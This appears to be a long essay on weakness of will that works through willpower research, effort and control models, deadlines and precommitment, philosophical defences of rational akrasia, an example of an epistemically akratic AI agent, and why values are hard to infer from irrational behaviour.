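None of this explains why restraint takes effort. For years, the leading answer was that willpower is a limited resource. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues reported that people who had just done one task requiring self-control gave up sooner on the next. They compared willpower to a muscle that tires, and later suggested that it depends on glucose for energy.

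Alexander notes that the key results have failed to replicate, and that people who know more about glucose physiology think the theory makes no sense. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Some researchers still defend the effect and dispute whether the replications used suitable tasks.

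An earlier finding was evidence against the idea that self-control literally gets exhausted. People who merely expected a demanding task later showed the same drop in self-control as people who had completed one. Those expecting the task had not used anything up, so they were presumably saving their effort or no longer thought the present task was worth it.

Even if willpower did run out, that would explain little about the tenant. We would expect her to leave the form alone after hard days at work and fill it in on a quiet Sunday morning, but in nine years, with more than four hundred Sundays, she hasn't filled it in.

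### Effort as a sign of something better to do

Another explanation is that the feeling of effort reflects what a person gives up by concentrating. Some mental processes, especially those used for planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them on one task has an opportunity cost, the value of their next-best use. In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, Kurzban and Myers (2013) propose that the unpleasant feeling of effort is how a person experiences this cost, and that it motivates her to put less of her mind into the task.

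The next-best use may just be daydreaming. As *Feeling the force* explains, daydreaming is immediately rewarding and always available, and a demanding memory task leaves less room for it than an easy one. The demanding task should therefore feel more effortful even if no resource in the brain is running low. If the reward for finishing is fixed, people should also become more reluctant to continue the longer the task goes on.

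Alexander objects that the feeling of effort doesn't match real opportunity costs at all. He asks why playing the computer game *Civilization* for ten hours feels as if it has no opportunity cost, while putting away dishes for five seconds feels as if it has an enormous one.

A defender could answer that effort depends on the rate of loss, not on how long the loss will last. Say the game gives him 5 units of immediate reward per minute, putting away dishes gives 0.5, and his next-best pastime gives 2. The game feels effortless because it gives him 3 units per minute more than the next-best pastime. The dishes feel bad because they give him 4.5 units per minute less than the game, although over five seconds he loses less than 0.4 of a unit. If effort depends only on immediate rewards, it also doesn't reflect the sleep and work he will miss because of the game.

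This reply saves the account, but it implies that effort, though a useful guide for choosing between pastimes, is a poor one for short chores and for anything whose benefits come later. Those are the cases where people most often complain of lacking willpower. The reply does fit the tenant's case. Half an hour on the form would bring her much less immediate reward than half an hour of a film, so the form feels effortful however much the pension is worth.

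It is also unclear how a brain would find the next-best use of its attention, since a person could be doing an almost unlimited number of things at any moment. Perhaps it considers only a few familiar ones. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats opportunity cost as one of four limits, alongside energy and the small number of tasks that the brain's control processes can handle at once. The fourth is that these processes may weaken the longer they work. If several of these limits operate together, effort will still be limited even if an experiment rules out one of them.

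### The expected value of control

*The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) combines the benefits and drawbacks of control in one calculation. Control here means whatever lets a person pursue a goal despite distractions or strong habits. The standard laboratory example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word "green" printed in red ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so saying "red" requires control.

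A control signal has an identity (name the ink, ignore the word) and an intensity. The expected value of applying it in a given situation is

$$\mathrm{EVC}(\text{signal},\text{state})=\sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i\mid\text{signal},\text{state})\,\mathrm{Value}(\text{outcome}_i)-\mathrm{Cost}(\text{signal}).$$

The sum is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is given the signal. The cost rises with the signal's intensity. According to the theory, the brain estimates the sum minus the cost for several signals and applies the signal with the highest estimate.

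In this invented example of the tenant's evening, finishing the form tonight is worth 20 in the first case and 40 in the second. In the third it is worth 20, but she thinks her employer ignores half of all forms.

| Control applied | Cost | Chance she finishes | EVC, form worth 20 | EVC, form worth 40 | EVC, worth 20 but half ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Moderate** | 6 | 50% | 4 | 14 | −1 |
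| **Strong** | 20 | 90% | −2 | 16 | −11 |

In the first case she should apply moderate control, and she will still watch the film half the time. If the value doubles, strong control becomes worthwhile. If she has doubts about her employer, it is best not to try.

Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested both of these influences in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*. Participants exerted more control when good performance brought a larger reward, and when the reward depended more on their performance. The second finding may matter for the tenant, because nothing in her experience has shown that filling in optional forms gets results.

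Shenhav and colleagues think the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, works out how much control to apply. In the Stroop task and similar tasks, people usually respond faster to a difficult item if the previous item was also difficult, apparently because they are still applying extra control. In one group of patients, that advantage disappeared after surgery on this region. The region is also active in many other situations, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* describes its computations as still unclear. The formula could be right even if the proposed location is wrong.

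What remains is to explain why finishing the form tonight should be worth as little as 20 to someone who could gain thousands of pounds. The theory's definition of value suggests an answer:

$$\mathrm{Value}(\text{outcome})=\mathrm{ImmediateReward}(\text{outcome})+\gamma\,\max_i \mathrm{EVC}(\text{signal}_i,\text{outcome})$$

The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of the last term, the value of skipping the form tonight includes the chance to fill it in tomorrow. If each day's delay loses the tenant 1 unit and she is sure she will fill in the form tomorrow, finishing tonight gains her only about 1 unit, so even moderate control, which subtracts 6 units, isn't worthwhile.

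But if she correctly expects tomorrow to be just like today, some control tonight is clearly worthwhile, because with *γ* at 0.999, never filling in the form loses her all 1,000 units. With moderate control every evening, she would finish in two evenings on average. As with present bias and the dual-self model, she can delay for nine years only if she keeps overestimating what she will do tomorrow.

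Whether the tenant is akratic in this model depends on whether her better judgement takes the effort of control into account. If it does, then on an evening when control isn't worth the effort, she judges it better to watch the film and does so, which isn't akratic. If her judgement only compares having filled in the form with having watched the film, while a separate process weighs the effort of control, she can judge the form better and still watch the film. She can also be akratic when she applies the right amount of control and it fails, as moderate control does half the time in the example.

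*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, in the case of habits, why the theory also needs no homunculus to decide when to apply control. The brain applies control when habit alone wouldn't bring about the desired outcome, and it makes this choice based on reward, as it does other choices. But it still has to estimate the value of each control signal, and the formula doesn't account for the computation this takes.

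### Setting goals for a short-sighted worker

Some of a person's failures come from a worker who is willing but can't see far enough ahead. Singhi and colleagues ask what a far-sighted manager should do if she can't do the work herself and must rely on such a worker.

The manager chooses a series of intermediate goals $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$ that solves

$$\varepsilon_1^{\star},\dots,\varepsilon_k^{\star}=\arg\max_{\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k}\mathbb{E}_{P(\alpha)}\bigl[\phi_{s_0}^{G}(\alpha)\bigr]$$

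where *α* is the worker, *P*(*α*) is what the manager believes about the worker's abilities, $s_0$ is the starting situation, and *G* is the list of intermediate goals followed by the final one. The function *φ* measures how well the worker is likely to do on the final goal. Intermediate goals have no value of their own here. A good one is simply a goal that makes this particular worker do better in the end.

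On the simulated farm, five quantities start between 10 and 90, and the worker has 20 rounds to bring them close to zero using costly resources. Crowding grows by half every round if left alone, so a Crowding of 2 would reach about 6,650 after 20 rounds. A worker who looks only one round ahead has no reason to reduce it before a larger quantity that isn't growing.

The researchers allowed the manager one intermediate goal covering two of the five quantities, and used simulations to search for the best one. That goal was to bring Crowding within 2 of zero and SpaceWorms within 6 of 4, and it raised the simulated workers' scores tenfold. The final target for SpaceWorms was zero, so a helpful intermediate goal needn't match the final goal exactly.

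People benefited much less. The researchers tested 302 online participants on the same farm, and about half of them had to reach the intermediate goal first.

| | With the intermediate goal | Without it | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 1.33 | 1.23 | No |
| **Participants with a positive score** | 43.3% | 31.6% | Yes |
| **Resources used** | 494 | 860 | Yes |
| **Median distance score (lower is better)** | 492 | 988 | No |

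Singhi and colleagues call these findings inconclusive but broadly consistent with a small benefit. Once Crowding passed a certain point, nobody could bring it back under control. This made scores vary so much that even large differences could have been due to chance. The participants had also passed a practice round, and some may have seen the danger of Crowding for themselves.

Near goals should work better than distant ones when success depends on an early step whose importance the worker can't see. A worker who can already see through to the end has little use for near goals. In principle more goals are better, but the manager has limited time to set them, and the worker needs some independence.

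The model also assumes that the worker adopts whatever goal he receives. Adopting the goal is often the hard part for someone managing herself. The tenant doesn't need to plan far ahead to fill in four pages. She could set herself the goal of completing page one on Monday, but that page is as dull as the rest, and the part of her that prefers films has no reason to adopt the goal.

### Precommitment, rewards for steps and deadlines

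If restraint takes effort and people know it, they should sometimes give something up to have fewer options. This is called precommitment, and Christmas clubs are an example. The personal rules that Ainslie describes serve a similar purpose without outside enforcement. Gabaix and Laibson's agent, who merely foresees the future poorly, would have no reason to restrict herself.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with clients of a bank in the Philippines. They offered some clients an account that paid no extra interest and locked up their savings until a date or an amount the client chose. Of those offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than the comparison group's. At least some people therefore want restrictions and save more with them. The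 reasons the other 72% declined are less clear. Some may have had no problem with saving, some may have worried about emergencies, and others may have trusted themselves too much.

Another approach is to pay people for each step. Kevin Volpp and colleagues offered employees of an American company $100 for completing a programme to stop smoking, $250 for quitting within six months, and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months. Around the time the payments ended, 14.7% of these employees had quit, compared with 5.0% of those given only information. Six months later the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

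A payment of $750 is very little compared with the value of the extra years a smoker can expect from quitting. If people weighed near and distant benefits equally, it should have had little effect on them. The effect makes more sense if people give near rewards much more weight than distant ones when deciding how much control to apply. But the payments changed the total reward as well as its timing, and some smokers may have responded to the attention. A stricter test would offer two groups the same total, one in instalments and the other as a lump sum at the end.

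The best evidence about the tenant's own problem comes from a company that gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k). They were free to answer no. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues compared these employees with others hired after the company had dropped the requirement and left people to enrol when they liked. The requirement raised early enrolment by 28 percentage points. (The company also replaced its paper forms with a telephone system when it dropped the requirement, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

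A deadline of this kind removes the option of filling in the form tomorrow, which made tonight's effort look pointless in the calculation above. It doesn't change the value of the pension, restore anyone's willpower, or make other ways of spending the evening less attractive. Many of the employees who enrolled because of the deadline had evidently been able to make the effort all along.

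## Whether akratic action is rational, and by what standard

If every part of the tenant is doing about as well as it can, she might ask why her evening with the film counts as irrational. The answer depends on the standard, and *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia* (Hinchman, 2012) distinguishes two. By the first, a person is rational when her attitudes fit together, so it is irrational for the tenant to judge that she ought to fill in the form while intending to watch the film, whatever the form is worth. By the second, she is rational when what she thinks and does responds to the reasons she has. An akratic act can meet the second standard because people register reasons through emotions and habits as well as through deliberate judgement, and sometimes emotions and habits register them better.

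### When the judgement is wrong

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up among slave owners and judges that he ought to turn Jim in, but he can't bring himself to do it. He is akratic, but hardly any reader wishes he had shown more self-control.

Alison McIntyre argued in 1990 that akrasia can be rational because the judgement it goes against can be mistaken. *Rational Akrasia* (Brunero 2013) discusses such a case. A man judges that he ought to take the day off because he thinks he would get nothing done at the office. He goes in anyway and has a productive day. His own aims supported going in, although he didn't know it.

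This man may just have been lucky. Nomy Arpaly's defence of akrasia doesn't rely on luck. She thinks emotions and habits can track a person's reasons more dependably than deliberate judgement does, as Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim seems to. She claims only that acting against one's judgement can be more rational than following it. This is no use as advice, because nobody could sensibly deliberate about whether to be akratic.

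Karen Jones adds the condition that the person must be committed to being guided by reasons, which involves monitoring which of her reactions deserve trust. Suppose a nurse judges from the charts that a patient can go home, but can't bring herself to sign the discharge. If she has spent years learning which of her worries to take seriously, her reluctance may express that commitment better than her judgement does.

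Robert Audi appeals to coherence instead. In his example, John believes he ought to keep his daughter in on Saturday night because she was on the phone when she should have been studying. When he goes to tell her, he sees how upset she will be and lets her off with a stern rebuke, though he still believes he ought to keep her in. But John also wants to avoid hurting her or provoking her to rebel, and his belief that he ought to punish her fits badly with the rest of his character. Audi concludes that letting her go out fits John's outlook as a whole and is therefore rational on balance.

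These arguments give the tenant little help. Huck, John and the man who went to the office all had mistaken judgements, whereas hers seems correct, and her wish to watch the film doesn't reflect a drawback of the pension that she has overlooked. The arguments do show that a person can do better by acting against her deliberate judgement.

### More rational, but still irrational

Brunero accepts that John may be more rational in letting his daughter go than he would have been in punishing her. But one option can be better than another when both are bad, and John had a third option. He could have stopped believing that he ought to punish her, and then let her go without any conflict. Brunero compares him to a driver parked on a railway line who could escape the train by going forwards, but instead reverses over somebody's dog. It would be a poor defence to say that reversing was reasonable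 on balance because it saved him from the train.

The comparison assumes that John can drop his belief as easily as the driver can change gear. Brunero therefore describes another father, Jack, who recognises that he has too little evidence for his belief that he ought to punish his daughter, but knows that he can't get rid of it. Therapy might eventually help, but he has to decide now. Jack's forward gear is broken, so to speak, and Brunero concludes that his akrasia is not irrational, although the belief itself may be. He also allows for a person who rationally believes that she ought to be akratic. (A rich eccentric might have offered her a fortune for it.)

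Unlike Jack, Huck doesn't think he lacks evidence for the morality he grew up with, and the tenant thinks her judgement about the pension is well supported. Huck and the tenant are both irrational by the standard of coherence, even though Huck does something admirable. That seems acceptable, as long as nobody assumes that an irrational act must be bad.

### Letting the conflict change the judgement

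Hinchman agrees that akrasia itself is never rational, but thinks it can be the start of good reasoning. Whether it can depends largely on how we word the requirement that an akratic person violates. On a "narrow-scope" reading, anyone who judges that she ought to do something must intend to do it. On a "wide-scope" reading, which the philosopher John Broome defends, she must only avoid having the judgement without the intention, so she can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the judgement. The narrow reading therefore requires Huck to intend to hand Jim over, while the wide one allows him to stop judging that he ought to.

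Some philosophers doubt that anyone can reason from lacking an intention to act to changing their judgement that they should act. Niko Kolodny describes a closely related move as wishful thinking, because committing oneself to an action doesn't create good reasons for it. Hinchman answers with examples. In one, a man concludes that he should invest in a certain stock, reaches for his phone, and pulls back. If he is merely afraid, it would be cowardly to give in. But he may sense that he is a poor judge of such things, at least today. His mistrust makes him deliberate again, even though it doesn't point to any particular reason he overlooked, and he gives up his earlier answer simply by reopening the question.

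On this view, rationality requires Huck to resolve the conflict but doesn't determine how. How he should resolve it depends on whether the judgement deserves his trust from his own point of view, so he can still make a mistake. Hinchman imagines an inverted Huck who judges that he ought to help Jim, can't bring himself to disregard the law, and abandons what was in fact the right judgement. Hinchman thinks that even this could be praiseworthy reasoning.

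People may mistake any reluctance for mistrust. The tenant could tell herself every evening that her failure to pick up the form casts doubt on whether it is worth filling in. To take that doubt seriously, she would have to reread the leaflet, redo the sum and see whether she still reached the same verdict. If she did, she would have to fill in the form or remain irrational. If she has not checked her verdict in nine years, she can't defend her akrasia as reconsideration.

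### How people rate their own choices

These arguments rely on what philosophers are inclined to call irrational. Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022), in *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, asked a wider group of people. In their first study, 505 participants each imagined either being on a diet when a colleague brought their favourite pastries to work, or having a job application letter to write when a favourite film came on television. They rated the value of each option, all things considered, said which they would choose, and then rated how rational their choice was, from −3 to +3.

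Of the 121 people who chose the pastry or the film, 54 had rated the other option higher, compared with 19 of the 384 who chose the diet or the letter.

Participants could have been planning to write the letter the next day, so the researchers repeated the film version with 302 new people and a midnight deadline. The average rationality ratings were as follows.

| | Choice matched their own values | Choice went against their own values |
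|---|---|---|
| **Wrote the letter** | +2.43 | +0.50 |
| **Watched the film** | −0.50 | −1.71 |

People who went against their own values considered themselves less rational, as Davidson would expect. But in both studies, their ratings depended more on whether they had chosen the sensible option. People who would akratically write the letter, despite valuing the film more, rated themselves as more rational than people who would watch the film in line with their values.

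In the second study, 28 of the 46 people who chose the film had rated the letter higher. When the researchers asked whether they wanted to change anything, only three wanted to change their decision, and the rest stood by their answers.

Messerli and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that participants thought they ought to stick to the diet or write the letter. On their theory, attitudes are irrational when they can't all succeed. An intention to watch the film fully succeeds only if no better option is available, so it can't fully succeed if the participant is right that writing the letter is better.

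The evidence has several weaknesses. Participants predicted their own behaviour in imaginary situations, and the researchers didn't ask them which option they thought they ought to choose. Someone who rated the letter as more valuable may have been thinking about her career rather than what she should do that evening. In the first study, only 19 people chose the sensible option against their own ratings. The results still suggest that people ordinarily use "rational" to mean a mixture of coherence and doing what one should, so readers may well understand "akrasia is rational" in different ways.

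### Acting for "part of me"

Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* focuses on parts of a person, which the debate has hardly mentioned so far. He describes someone who cares a bit more about her career when she is at work and a bit more about her family when she is at home. Her "work self" and "family self" have to share a life, so they benefit from reaching a fair compromise and treating it as what "I" want. Suppose they settle on leaving for work at nine, but one morning she thinks, "I have most reason to leave at nine, but the part of me currently in control has most reason to leave at ten", and she leaves at ten.

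Sebo counts an agent as akratic if she has somewhat different beliefs, desires or habits in different situations, attributes attitudes both to herself as a person and to her current self, and does what she judges best for her current self while judging another option best for her as a person. Often she will also attribute the act to herself as a whole person, which makes it look irrational or compulsive, but she can be akratic without doing so.

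The account preserves two claims that usually conflict, because the akratic agent acts on one best judgement and against another. Sebo also argues that she can be rational. What "I" want is something like an average over many situations, while the current self acts. He compares her to someone who thinks that her family has most reason to move to California but that she has most reason to try to get them to move to New York. Buying a one-way ticket to California would be an irrational way for her to act on that second judgement.

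He thinks such cases are exceptions. Each self usually needs the others' cooperation and has no better claim to be right than they do, so it has strong reasons to accept the compromise. Even when one self can rationally ignore the compromise, doing so may be selfish. A person's other selves may then be justified in restraining it, for instance by asking a friend to take her car keys if she thinks about going to the bar.

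Sebo's selves are much more sophisticated than most of the subagents in this literature, because each is the whole person as she is in a certain situation and can judge what is best for itself. A stored value for evenings on the sofa makes no such judgement, so the tenant would be akratic in Sebo's sense only if she also thought something like "the film is best for me as I am tonight".

If she does think that, her judgement about the form may no longer be the kind that akrasia requires. If "I ought to fill in the form" only describes what suits her on average, she can ignore it tonight without going against her verdict about tonight. Sebo acknowledges that his account resembles one of Hare's, on which a weak-willed person who says she ought to do something else only means that other people think it best. He replies that people identify with their other selves much more than with any community,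 so the conflict is partly internal. This explains why the conflict feels like akrasia, but doesn't fully show that it is akrasia in the strict sense.

### From sound parts to a rational person

Even if the part in control acts rationally, the person may not. Suppose three of the tenant's parts bid on how to spend the evening, and each bid accurately reflects, on a common scale, how much is at stake for that part's own concern.

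| | Fill in the form | Watch the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Part concerned with money** | 6 | 0 |
| **Part concerned with being organised** | 4 | 0 |
| **Part concerned with comfort** | −1 | 7 |
| **Total** | 9 | 7 |

She watches the film if the strongest single bid wins, but fills in the form if the bids are added together. Better estimates wouldn't help her, because her estimates are already correct and the fault is in the rule that combines them.

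A person's preferences can also be inconsistent when each of her parts has consistent preferences. Suppose the tenant could also go to bed early, and her three parts decide between each pair of options by majority vote. The first part ranks the form first, then the film, then bed. The second prefers the film, then bed, then the form, and the third prefers bed, then the form, then the film. The form beats the film by two votes to one, the film beats bed, and bed beats the form, so whichever option she chooses, two of her parts would prefer a different one.

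A good policy does not make every act that follows it rational. Suppose the tenant always leaves optional forms blank. Out of every 100 forms, this saves her 1 unit of trouble on each of 99 and loses her 50 units on the other, so she gains 49 overall. The policy would be hard to fault if finding the valuable form took too much work, but she has already judged that the pension form is worth filling in. If she left forms blank except when she had judged them worth filling in, she would avoid the loss of 50 and gain 99. Her policy is therefore a good excuse for leaving the pension form blank only if her judgements about forms are too unreliable to follow.

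### When a reliable judgement should not have a veto

A judgement can be very reliable overall and still be a poor guide when it conflicts with another process. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) demonstrates this for belief. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief. In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly concludes from a program's source code that the program has a security flaw. A highly reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't find a specific mistake. The part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, yet the agent keeps its conclusion.

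Philosophers disagree about how the agent should respond to the warning. Some think the warning removes the agent's justification for its conclusion, so the agent should give up the conclusion. Others think the agent should give up the mistaken self-assessment, and a third group thinks it may be justified in keeping both.

Agolli asks which policy would work best over 1,000 conclusions that have triggered such warnings. Of these, 100 come from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion gains 1 unit, keeping a defective one loses 1, and giving up either scores 0. An agent that keeps every conclusion therefore scores −800, compared with 0 for one that gives them all up.

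Now suppose the process that decides which conclusions to keep has an internal signal that the self-assessment can't use. The signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the defective ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound and 45 defective ones, and scores 50.

The self-assessment has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check. Out of 1,000 conclusions, it approves 60, of which 40 are sound, and rejects 940, of which 880 are defective, so it is right about 920. But among the conclusions it rejects, the other process keeps 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the defective ones. The other process therefore keeps 101 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of them are sound. If the self-assessment could veto these, the agent's score would fall from 50 to 37. A veto makes a difference only when the two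 processes disagree, and most of the self-assessment's correct judgments are about conclusions the agent was going to give up anyway.

The self-assessment is still useful for deciding which conclusions to check. Suppose reporting a defective conclusion also loses 1 unit, and checking a conclusion first loses 0.2 units. The agent should then check the 101 disputed conclusions, of which 44 are defective, but not the 39 that both processes accept, of which only one is defective. It can do as well as possible while remaining akratic if it keeps the disputed conclusions and checks them before reporting them.

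Agolli chose these figures to show that such an agent is possible, but nobody has shown that one exists. Researchers have found internal signals in language models that predict errors better than the models' own assessments do. But a correct answer can come from defective reasoning, and no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether the reasoning is sound. The example also assumes that the self-assessment approves whatever is more likely than not to be sound, and that it has no information about the other process's track record. With that information, it would approve the disputed conclusions and the akrasia would disappear.

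The result also depends on the stakes. If keeping a defective conclusion lost 3 units instead of 1, the agent that followed the signal would score 95 − 135 = −40, and it would do better to give up every conclusion.

The same reasoning suggests a test for akratic action. A motive that conflicts with a person's judgement is worth heeding if it conflicts with bad judgements much more often than good ones, allowing for how common each is and how much is at stake. Huck's sympathy might pass this test. Even a doubt too weak to overturn a belief can be a good reason to postpone an irreversible step. A person can keep her judgement and delay acting on it while she checks it, though Huck may not have time to do so.

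A conflict between an agent's conclusion and its self-assessment doesn't show which is mistaken. Agolli describes another agent, which concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. This agent should give up its conclusion, whereas the agent that found the security flaw has the same kind of conflict but should correct its self-assessment.

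The tenant seems more like the auditing agent. She overcomes her reluctance when a form comes with a penalty but not when it doesn't, almost regardless of what the form is worth. She could test this by listing all the forms she once judged worth filling in and finding out what each would have brought her. If she had mostly skipped the worthless ones, her reluctance would have been responding to something her judgement missed.

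## What can be inferred about an agent's values from akratic behaviour

A stranger who knew only that the tenant had left the form blank for nine years would probably conclude that she doesn't want the money. Economists reason in much the same way when they infer a person's preferences from her choices. This inference works if she chooses what she values most. But if she sometimes makes mistakes, her choices reflect those as well as her values, and an observer has to separate the two.

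The usual way to allow for mistakes is to treat them as random, as Daw and colleagues' model does, so that a person usually, but not always, picks the option she values more. If *β* is 1 in that model's choice rule and the form is worth 1 unit more to the tenant than the film, she should fill it in on 73% of evenings, and the chance that she leaves it blank ten evenings in a row is about two in a million. After ten such evenings, an observer using this model will be almost sure that she values the film more, and each further one will make him surer.

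Akratic mistakes all go in the same direction, so they don't average out as random ones do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

### Three people who leave the form blank

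Suppose three people have the same form to fill in, which takes 6 units of trouble and brings in some money. The money is worth 2 units to the first person and 20 to each of the others. The second has present bias and counts everything after tonight at half its value. The third plans ahead, but her search gets past the trouble to the money only 20% of the time, as in the pruning experiments.

| | Hardly wants the money | Has present bias | Stops searching early |
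|---|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary evening** | 2 − 6 = −4, so she leaves it | Tonight is worth 4 and tomorrow 7, so she waits | 0.2 × 20 − 6 = −2, so she leaves it |
| **The last evening before a deadline** | −4, so she leaves it | 4, so she fills it in | −2, so she leaves it |
| **A friend adds up the total for her** | −4, so she leaves it | Still 4 tonight and 7 tomorrow, so she waits | 20 − 6 = 14, so she fills it in |

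An observer could watch a thousand ordinary evenings without telling these people apart, but one deadline and one helpful friend would be enough. The field evidence fits present bias better than an unfinished search, since a deadline raised early enrolment sharply while explaining the match hardly changed contributions. (These were different employees at different companies, so the comparison is rough.)

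None of the three is strictly akratic, since each acts on her own judgement. An akratic tenant might judge the form by its full value of 14 while some part of her halved the value of the money. She would behave just like the person with present bias, so only what she said would distinguish them.

More complicated explanations also fit this behaviour. Someone who cares nothing for money but hates to miss a deadline would also fill in the form on the last evening. Another test could rule out that explanation, but a still more complicated one might fit the new result too.

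### Any values can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of testing closes off such explanations. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is a policy *π*, a list of what she would do in every situation. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if

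$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Even if an observer knows an agent's whole policy *π*, including what she would do under every possible deadline and default, some planner produces *π* for any given reward function. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always output *π*.

| What the tenant values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| **A home, a pension and pleasant evenings** | She plans fairly well but has present bias |
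| **Nothing at all** | She follows a fixed list of actions |
| **Doing exactly what she does** | She always takes the best immediate action |
| **Doing anything except what she does** | She always takes the worst immediate action |
| **Losing her home and having miserable evenings** | She is extremely bad at getting what she wants |

All five descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, even though the third implies that she has never made a mistake and the fourth implies that every choice she has made was a mistake.

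Economists have long known about a milder version of the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs, going back to 1993, that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't fully reveal her rewards. Suppose we change her rewards by adding 5 units of satisfaction for reaching the middle of a task and subtracting 5 for leaving it. Every complete route has the same total as before, so her choices don't change. An observer who confuses the old and new reward functions will still recommend the right route, whereas mixing up the two members of a pair in the table would reverse the recommendation.

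Suppose an assistant must either send in the tenant's form or shred it, and may assume nothing about her planner. Either choice could be the worst possible one for her. If he tosses a coin, his expected loss is half the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general result of this kind: whatever the assistant does, some compatible reward function makes his loss at least half the maximum.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

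Scientists face similar problems, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is a million bits long. Running that pair produces the tenant's policy, and perhaps 100 more bits of code turn the policy into the pair in which she values nothing and follows a fixed list. So this absurd pair is at most about 100 bits longer than the simplest one, and the other absurd pairs are almost as easy to build.

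They also argue for the conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable description of these people must specify how much of each price came from this bias and how much from taste, and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person may change his mind about which choices are rational. This suggests that the boundary between bias and taste is extra information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

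The conjecture is the weaker half of the argument. The reasonable pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce such complicated behaviour. If so, the absurd pairs are longer, because they have to be built from it. Similarly, physicists still favour simple theories even though the universe can be described with laws that do nothing and an initial state that lists everything that will ever happen.

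Small differences in length matter a lot if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability. If the reasonable pair is the million-bit one, it is 2<sup>100</sup> times as probable as a rival 100 bits longer. If the reasonable pair is instead 1,000 bits longer than the shortest pair, that same rival is at least 2<sup>900</sup> times as probable as the reasonable pair. Nobody can calculate these lengths, so the conjecture is hard to settle.

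But the reply doesn't deal with the last row of the table. Reversing the sign of every value and the direction of every choice leaves behaviour unchanged. A program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest, and a list of dislikes is as short as a list of likes. So we can hardly use simplicity to tell whether the tenant wants a home and mostly succeeds in keeping it, or wants to lose her home and has failed to for nine years. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change this.

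Resource rationality rules out absurd planners by assuming that people make good use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this might in theory provide a starting point for guessing people's planners, but that it would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that if evolution shaped the planner, the approach also assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't. Habits that would have helped a person's ancestors reproduce don't necessarily get her what she wants.

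### Which assumptions and data help

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) asks how many a learning algorithm would need.

In his optimistic scenario, the algorithm needs only a few labelled examples, such as a case of bias marked as bias, or the statement that people are at least weakly rational. It can then start to learn from everything people have written about motives. Without the labels, it would treat a psychology textbook as more behaviour to predict, rather than as information about motives. In his pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise. The effect of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight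 bias. The algorithm would therefore keep making mistakes wherever it had no label.

Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same values produce both, any difference between them must come from bias. This is promising for akrasia, where action and approval differ by definition. The tenant, for example, approves of filling in the form but watches films. However, the comparison shows only that there is a bias, not whether it affects the action or the approval. Huckleberry Finn approved of turning Jim in, and an observer who trusted his approval over his actions would have badly misjudged his values. Martin allows for this when he describes approval as less biased than action, "or at least differently" biased.

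The process behind a choice can also provide evidence about an agent's values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and Bob, who has been betting confidently, can beat her only with four tens. She calls, either because she wants to win and the odds favour her, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign of a strong hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted to win, but we would have to know which part of her brain represented the cards. Lesion studies in rats provide similar but much cruder evidence.

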